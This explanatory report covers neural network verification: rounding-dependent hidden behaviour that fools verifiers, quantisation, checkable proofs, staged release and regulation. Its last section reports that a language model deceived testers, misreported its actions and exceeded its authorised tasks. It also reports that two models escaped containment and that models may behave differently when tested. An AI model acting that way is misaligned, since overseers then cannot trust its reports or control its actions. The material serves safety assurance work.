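### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact real-number output, even though the verifier works with rounded numbers. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce.

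Careful rounding inside the verifier achieves only theoretical soundness. Suppose a verifier calculates the earlier sum as $(100{,}000{,}000-100{,}000{,}000)+1$. Its lower and upper bounds are both 1, the correct sum. A program that adds the numbers in the other order outputs 0, which is outside those bounds. Running the verifier with unlimited precision wouldn't help, because the program would still round.

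To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues added hidden components to a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the numerical precision or the order of additions. The altered networks had 98.11% accuracy in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. For one network, processing ten images at a time instead of one, on the same type of GPU setup, was enough to switch between these accuracies.

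Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, a main part of the tool that won the 2025 competition. Of the three networks that depended on order, every configuration detected the easiest, four detected the intermediate one, and none detected the hardest. None detected the network that depended on precision either. The researchers attribute the four detections of the intermediate network to luck, since nothing in the methods guarantees them.

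This is strong evidence that a theoretically sound verifier can approve a network that fails in use. The result for the hardest network is less worrying, because its hidden behaviour never appeared in the eight environments Szász and colleagues tried. They also prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the program always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. A carmaker could arrange this for a small braking network by fixing the processor, the library and the number of inputs per run. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every order, which they suspect is NP-hard.

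### Would an ordinary search produce such a network?

An ordinary search is unlikely to produce such a network by accident. The best direct evidence comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). It examines Lipschitz-based certificates from a program that *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) had proved correct for networks computed in exact arithmetic.

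On three networks trained without interference, an attack found no test image whose certificate failed at the usual radius. Certificates failed only for specially constructed images, at radii of about two millionths or less. Murray then gave the networks large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic, as in the braking example. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the attack refuted 24 certificates for handwritten digits, 204 for clothing images and 370 for small photographs, between 0.25% and 7.9% of those issued.

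The attack can miss failures, and three fairly small networks aren't representative of every search space. Still, nothing in ordinary training favors huge constants that cancel, and weight decay penalizes large weights. Engineers can also check for them. If no intermediate value exceeds 1,000, each single-precision rounding changes a value by at most about 0.00003. Requiring a margin of 0.1, rather than any positive margin, then leaves plenty of room for rounding errors in a small network, unless later weights greatly amplify them.

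The risk is higher when the search uses the verifier's results to choose candidates. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves one in every 1,000 unsafe candidates. If 2% of all candidates are truly safe, about 5% of the approved ones are unsafe. If only 0.01% are truly safe, about 91% of the approved ones are unsafe. An evolutionary search could make this worse by producing more candidates similar to those wrongly approved.

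Tobler and colleagues found that an earlier certifier underestimated the sensitivity of layers with very small weights, a bug that such a search could exploit without any attacker. Scaling one layer down and the next one up leaves the network's function essentially unchanged, but the certifier then wrongly reported that 98.42% of test images were classified correctly and robustly. An attack changed the network's answer for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. A search that rewarded this score could drift towards such weights, which would raise the score without reducing accuracy.

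Searches can also favour networks that only narrowly meet the specification. The training loop by Zavatteri and colleagues corrects each counterexample by the smallest possible amount, which can leave a network just inside the specification, where rounding matters most. Requiring a larger margin during training reduces this risk. Reserving one verifier for the final network makes it less likely that the search has adapted to that verifier's mistakes. This is especially useful when a language model writes the candidates and might exploit flaws in the evaluator.

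### Reducing precision after the search

Engineers often convert a finished network to lower precision, such as 8-bit integers, to make it run faster and use less energy. This conversion, called quantisation, changes the function the network computes, so a proof about the original network no longer applies.

Suppose a chip must round the constant 15.1 in the braking margin to a multiple of some step, while everything else stays exact.

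| Step | Stored constant | Lowest margin | Braking formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 1 | Holds |
| 1 | 15 | 0 | Fails |
| 1/8 | 15.125 | 0.125 | Holds |

The coarsest version passes and a finer one fails. Lechner (2022), in *Learning Verifiable Representations*, likewise finds that robustness doesn't steadily improve or worsen as the number of bits increases. A proof for the 8-bit version therefore doesn't necessarily hold for a 16-bit version, or vice versa.

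Bit-exact verification analyses the low-precision network itself. It describes each addition, multiplication and rounding step as an operation on individual bits, and a solver then checks whether any combination of input bits violates the specification. Lechner developed several such methods and found that quantisation affected the robustness of realistic networks. Integer arithmetic also has the advantage that the order of additions does not change the sum, as long as no intermediate result exceeds the available range.

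If the braking network's two inputs are 8-bit, the carmaker can check it without a solver by running the actual program on every input pair in the specified region. If the sensors divide distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second into 256 values each, that region contains 86 × 213 = 18,318 pairs. This test is a proof about the running network if the program is deterministic and the sensors can deliver no other values. It isn't feasible for a network that reads 784-pixel digit images, which has $256^{784}$ possible inputs.

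Either way, the carmaker should quantise the network before verifying it. If the deployed network will use 8-bit precision, the search should also score its candidates at that precision.

### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers have bugs and rounding errors of their own. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says that directly proving a mature verifier correct is nearly infeasible because it is a large, complex library. Instead, the verifier can output a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that only the checker then has to be proved correct.

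For the braking formula, the verifier can assume that the margin $m$ is zero or negative somewhere in the region and derive a contradiction:

$$m=-d+v+15.1, \quad d\le 20, \quad v\ge 5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m\ge -20+5+15.1=0.1.$$

This contradicts $m\le 0$. In a larger network, the verifier multiplies many such equations and inequalities by suitable numbers before adding them. The verifier may need a long search to find these multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do with exact fractions. If the verifier has split the problem by the signs of the ReLU inputs, the proof needs a contradiction for every branch and an argument that the branches cover all cases.

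*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes such proofs in a standard format for an independent checker. The table gives the results of the verifier's parallel version. The third column counts the queries for which it reported that no counterexample exists.

| Benchmark | Queries solved | Properties reported as proved | Proofs checked and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
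| Aircraft collision advice | 155 of 180 | 110 | 98 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 20 of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Sentence classification | 895 of 1,080 | 263 | 216 |
| Handwritten digits | 269 of 540 | 215 | 207 |

Isac and colleagues report that over 99% of the proofs were valid. That figure excludes cases where the checker ran out of time or memory, and cases the verifier settled during preprocessing without writing a proof. Of the 598 properties listed as proved in the table, 527 (88%) had a fully checked proof.

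The remaining cases still show why checking is worthwhile. The checker rejected two proofs. For another query, the verifier wrongly reported that no counterexample existed, but its proof marked some steps as unproved. A carmaker that accepted only complete, valid proofs would have rejected all three.

The extra assurance takes considerable time. For the aircraft networks, the verifier averaged 618 seconds on 16 processor cores for each property it reported as proved, and the checks averaged another 1,014 seconds. The winner of the 2025 competition was much faster on these networks but did not produce comparable proofs. Long proofs add to the time, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens them by removing intermediate results that the verifier stored but never needed.

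Even a valid proof depends on the checker and on the translation of the network into equations. Isac and colleagues use a checker that is not formally verified. They know of only one verified checker for neural network proofs, and it can handle only small networks because it lacks basic optimisations. *TorchLean* (2026) reduces the translation problem by defining the network once in Lean and using that definition both to run and to verify it. Most checked proofs, including those from PICID, still describe a network with exact arithmetic, so they don't rule out rounding errors in the vehicle.

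### Certifiers that are themselves verified

A certifier based on Lipschitz constants is simple enough to verify directly. Tobler and colleagues wrote theirs in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against its specification. The program uses exact fractions, first to compute upper limits on the network's sensitivity and then to check each answer against them.

On handwritten digits, the program certified 95.74% of test images, only 0.02 percentage points fewer than the earlier, unverified certifier. Computing the sensitivity limits took 17 minutes, and each answer then took about 8 milliseconds. For a network that classifies small photographs, computing the limits took 19 hours. The network was only 57.7% accurate, and the program certified 46.12% of its answers. The certifier handles only ReLU networks without convolutions or added constants, and its proof assumes that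 the network runs in exact arithmetic.

Murray removes this last assumption by requiring a larger lead. If $m$ is the lead over another class, $L$ the limit on how quickly that lead can change, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted radius, the certificate requires

$$m > L\varepsilon + E,$$

where $E$ allows for rounding at the original input and at every input within the radius. The new certifier rejected all the certificates that the attack had refuted and still needed only milliseconds per image. The rounding allowance had little effect on the share of images certified and correctly classified, except for the small photographs. Murray recovered most of that loss by comparing the network with a higher-precision run before deployment.

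A proof assistant checked Murray's theory, but the Python program that issues the certificates is unverified. Tobler and colleagues verified their program but assumed that the network computes without rounding error. A user therefore has to trust either the Python code or that assumption.

### Binarised networks

Binarised networks avoid rounding because their values are single bits. Every weight is 1 or −1, and each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The whole network can then be written as a logical formula, and a solver can produce a proof that a checker can verify.

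Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver and a verified checker that handle binarized units directly instead of translating each into many small logical statements. They obtained checked proofs for 99% of the benchmark queries that have no counterexample, compared with 62% for the best earlier method, and their approach ran nine times as fast as earlier certified approaches. Proof checking also exposed a bug in their solver during development.

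The method can also estimate how many inputs violate a property. It gave certified answers to 86% of these queries, compared with 4% for the earlier method, and was 218 times as fast. Each estimate is accurate within a chosen factor with a chosen probability, and the certificate covers the reasoning behind it. The count treats every input equally, so a network with few violating inputs could still fail often if those inputs are common in practice.

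These results make binarised networks attractive for small safety functions. But each unit passes on only one bit, which usually reduces accuracy on difficult tasks. In the braking example, the distance and speed would also have to be converted into bits first. A carmaker could include binarised candidates in the search and choose one if it is accurate enough.

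## What checks are made before deployment?

Before release, engineers freeze the selected network, test it on data that the search never used, verify it against its specification and run it on the hardware it will use. They then release it in stages, with a monitor and a fallback. Each check misses some failures that another can catch. The main official rules and standards don't require a formal proof, though some recommend formal methods.

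### Freezing the candidate

The carmaker first has to decide whether to retrain the selected braking network. Retraining makes sense if the search used short training runs or if new recordings have arrived since. It has to happen before the other checks, because a statistical test or proof for the old weights doesn't apply to the new ones. Engineers can train the architecture with several random seeds, then choose among the resulting networks using validation data and by trying the verifier on each. Equally accurate networks can differ greatly in what a verifier can prove about them.

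The engineer then stores the weights together with the code that prepares the inputs, and computes a cryptographic hash of the files, a short string that changes if even one weight changes. Every later test report cites this hash. The engineer also records the search space, the score, the number of candidates and the data used at each stage.

Freezing catches mix-ups, such as a car that runs last month's weights under this month's test report. It doesn't reveal faults in the network itself, but without the record, nobody can later check whether calibration data leaked into the search.

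### Testing on untouched data

Suppose the carmaker has 5,000 encounters it has not yet used and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the advice is wrong in at most 1% of encounters. If it tests a single network that is no longer being changed, the exact binomial test allows at most 38 errors, or 0.76%. This catches a network whose validation score was due to luck. It misses situations that are absent from the recordings. It also misses very rare failures, since confirming even a 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 encounters without an error.

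If the network makes 45 errors and the engineer adjusts it in response, the 5,000 encounters have become part of the search. The engineer then needs to test the next version on fresh data or apply a statistical correction planned before the first test.

### Verifying the specification

The verifier checks the braking formula on the frozen weights, preferably with a required margin of 0.1 to allow for rounding errors. It catches failures in tiny regions that random tests would almost certainly miss. A second verifier built on a different method guards against bugs in the first.

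A proof can still cover the wrong inputs. Suppose the network expects the closing speed in kilometres per hour, but the engineer enters the specified range of 5 to 30 metres per second without converting it. The proof then covers only speeds from 1.4 to 8.3 metres per second and leaves out those from 8.3 to 30, where a wrong "hold" is most dangerous. Both verifiers would approve the network, because both would check the same wrong range. Someone who didn't write the formula should therefore review it and try a few inputs by hand.

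### Testing on the target hardware

Engineers next run the compiled program on the vehicle's processor and compare its outputs with the frozen network's on all 5,000 encounters. This catches errors from converting to lower precision and discrepancies from adding numbers in a different order. Replaying the raw sensor signals can also expose the mistake with the units. If both inputs are 8-bit, the engineers can run all 18,318 input pairs in the specified region to determine whether the compiled program satisfies the braking formula there.

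The test should also measure delay. If advice arrives 0.1 seconds late, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels another 3 metres before receiving it. The test should include the brakes too, to confirm that the advice "brake" slows the car. Even a full test on a track misses failures in situations that don't occur there, such as the camera not detecting a child in dark clothing.

### Releasing in stages

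In the first stage, the network can run in customers' cars without controlling them, while the software logs every case in which the network's output differs from the driver's action. This finds common situations that the recordings lacked, at little risk, but it can't show what would have happened if the car had followed the network's output.

The carmaker can then run a pilot that gives the network control in 1% of its cars. If the whole fleet has 500,000 braking encounters a day, the pilot cars would have 5,000. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 encounters would appear about every 20 days, and the carmaker would need 60 days for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the carmaker released the network to every car at once, about five such failures would occur a day. A pilot that runs only in summer would still miss failures caused by snow.

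### Monitoring with a fallback

Conditions can change after a successful release. In an earlier example, more night driving raised the error rate from 2.1% to 5.4%. If staff review 1,000 encounters a week, they should expect about 21 errors at the old rate and 54 at the new one. An alarm at 35 errors would detect the change in the first week more than 99% of the time and give a false alarm in fewer than one week in a hundred. The alarm works only if someone can determine afterwards what the right advice was.

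A monitor in the car has to judge each input without knowing the correct answer. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe one way to do this for a network that predicts whether a driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast. An algorithm first groups the data into clusters that each contain a single label. A verifier then finds a radius around the centre of each cluster within which the network's answer provably stays the same. The researchers suggest that these "safe regions" could serve as guards while the network is running. The braking software could accept "hold" only inside such a region and otherwise use the fallback. But the regions may cover only a small part of the possible inputs, and the proof doesn't show that the shared label is correct.

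The fallback needs its own analysis. A warning to the driver is not enough at high speed, because a driver who takes two seconds to react at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres, the full range of the sensor. A simple rule that brakes whenever the obstacle is within the stopping distance reacts faster, though it depends on the same sensor.

### What the rules ask

The broadest legal duties come from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and the developer must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires testing before a system goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer sets in advance. Learn-then-test fits this wording well, because the engineer fixes the error limit and the failure probability before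 looking at the calibration data. But the Act lets the developer choose the thresholds, and a limit of 5% wrong advice would be far too loose for braking.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws and requires only that future rules under those laws take the same requirements into account.

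Aviation has gone furthest in this direction. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that the specifications prepare for AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2), and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each branch of aviation. A network that brakes without the driver's approval would go beyond both levels.

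EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W-shaped development process in which engineers verify the trained model, then implement it for the target system and verify that version separately. The second verification should reveal rounding problems or faulty conversions. A 2024 NASA report also treats the conversion of a trained model into an executable program as a separate assurance issue, and includes formal methods among the possible kinds of evidence. EASA's guidance sets objectives and lets developers choose their tools, so a proof is one permitted way to meet the objectives.

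For road vehicles, the relevant document is ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification on safety and AI. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, reports that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends formal methods for high-risk systems, as do ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469. In the workflow the paper takes from these documents, a safety engineer derives a requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into a concrete specification, and an expert in formal methods translates that into a formula. They usually have to repeat this several times. The paper also reports that IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not consider neural networks for safety functions.

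Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers model updates after approval more directly than the other documents do. It lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their expected effects on benefit and risk. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. A plan for retraining on new data would not by itself cover a new architecture search. The carmaker could do something similar internally by deciding, before the first release, which changes are allowed and which checks each new version must pass.

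| Document | Status | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Permitted |
| EASA's AI specifications | Proposal of November 2025 | Permitted |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Recommended for high-risk systems |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Non-binding guidance | Permitted |

None of these documents appears to have separate rules for a network whose architecture was chosen by software. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document their main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise. For a network found by automated search, this should include the search space and the score used to compare candidates. The FDA distinguishes automatic from manual updates, but that distinction concerns changes to an approved device.

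Treating automatically designed networks the same as hand-designed ones is reasonable for proofs, but less so for test results, where selection bias grows with the number of candidates compared. Regulators could easily address this by asking every developer how many candidates they compared on the data they report.

### Two neural networks at CERN

There are still few published examples of formal verification in real installations. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* and found that real-world validation was persistently limited. Two examples come from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

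The first is a controller for the cooling towers of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The conventional method predicts the temperatures and repeatedly solves an optimisation problem, which takes more memory and computing power than the plant's industrial computers can easily provide. Engineers therefore trained a small network to imitate it. The network takes three temperatures as inputs, has four hidden layers of eight neurons each, and outputs one of three operating modes and a fan speed.

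In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) checked a neural network for six kinds of property. One required the fan to run at 60% to 100% of its maximum speed whenever the tower is in ventilation mode. The network violated this requirement, and the team saw the same fault when they entered the counterexample's temperatures into a simulator of the industrial computer.

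They also found cases in which the network left ventilation mode even though all the temperatures had risen. Small input changes could also switch the mode, but this happens at some inputs in any controller with several modes. The only property that held was that the output layer could not overflow numerically.

Finding the fan fault took 2,469 seconds with PLCverif, CERN's tool for checking the program code, and 1,049 seconds with Z3, a general-purpose solver. The specialised network verifier nnenum took under a second on other queries, but it could not check properties that involve both the mode and the fan speed. To use nnenum, the engineers also had to leave out the output layer's final step and split the network in two.

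The quickest way to check all the properties was to try every combination of temperatures at one decimal place, which took 288 seconds for 273,921 combinations. This speed advantage disappears with more inputs, as a fourth input with 100 possible values would raise the time to eight hours.

Mistakes can easily enter a specification. In the paper's printed listing, the fan property lacks the "NOT" that the neighbouring properties have, so it requires the fault instead of forbidding it. Two of the properties also use different numbers for ventilation mode. These mistakes are probably only in the printed listing, since the simulator confirmed the fault, but in a real safety check they could make a proof worthless.

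Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe the network as a preliminary version that they did not intend to deploy, and according to CERN slides on the same case, it was not yet in use. Verification exposed a fault before the network controlled any equipment, as it should at this stage.

The second network already helps operators align the bent crystals that steer stray particles out of the accelerator's beam. As a crystal rotates, the network processes signals from two radiation monitors and indicates when the crystal appears to be at the right angle. It takes up to 630 measurements from each monitor as input and has two convolutional layers, with 256 and 160 channels.

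In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier's robustness with attacks and did not try to prove it. Before each classification, the software subtracts the signal's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Both values depend on the input, so a verifier would need special bounds for this step. Further training on attacked signals raised accuracy under attack by up to 18.6% without reducing ordinary accuracy.

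Some of the provoked errors persisted over several consecutive readings, so waiting for a few readings to agree would not reliably filter them out. The risk is limited because human operators still make the decision, and they usually align the crystals with low-intensity beams. A search for a provable network could instead use fixed scaling, which is easy to bound, but the network might handle changes in the overall signal level less well.

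### Releasing large general models

The braking network can be proved to meet its requirement because that requirement is a formula about two numbers. A typical requirement for a large language model that carries out tasks with software tools is that it do only what the user has authorised. Nobody has a formula that captures this for every task, and such models are far too large for current verifiers. Developers therefore rely on behavioural tests and written arguments.

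In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after tests raised safety concerns. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that OpenAI did not consider this gain sufficient.

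Cancelling the launch was a real refusal, comparable to a Seldonian algorithm returning "no solution found", and it was commercially costly. But outsiders can't tell how strict the test was. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them. Comparison with a predecessor is also a weak standard, because a new model can be safer than the old one and still not be safe enough. And if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same evaluations, those evaluations become part of the search, like the carmaker's 5,000 encounters.

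A safety case is meant to let people examine the reasoning behind a release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for decisions about developing and releasing the most capable AI models.

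For the braking network, the main claim might be that the car avoids hitting obstacles ahead under stated conditions. This would rest on smaller claims about the sensor, the network, the software and the brakes, each with its own evidence. The proof of the braking formula would support only one of these claims, and a reviewer could see that the claim about the sensor depends on tests.

A safety case for a language model has the same structure, but most of its evidence comes from tests. Its weakest step is usually the inference that a model that stayed within its authorised tasks during testing will also do so in use. A safety case can expose this weakness but can't remove it. The test tasks are not a random sample of what users will ask, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently.

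Companies already have internal procedures for deciding whether to deploy a model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared three companies' safety policies and found that all three set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risk assessment for models released to the public and, for some risks, models used only inside the company. Internal use matters because a model can cause harm before release. The Free Press Journal reports that two OpenAI models have escaped containment since July and broken into the developer platform Hugging Face.

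Developers can enforce some limits outside the model, much as a fixed output layer forces the braking network to output "brake". A separate program can block every website that isn't on an approved list, whatever the model attempts. Engineers can test such a program thoroughly and may be able to verify it, because its rule is precise. But the program can't detect whether the model is using an approved website for an unauthorised purpose.
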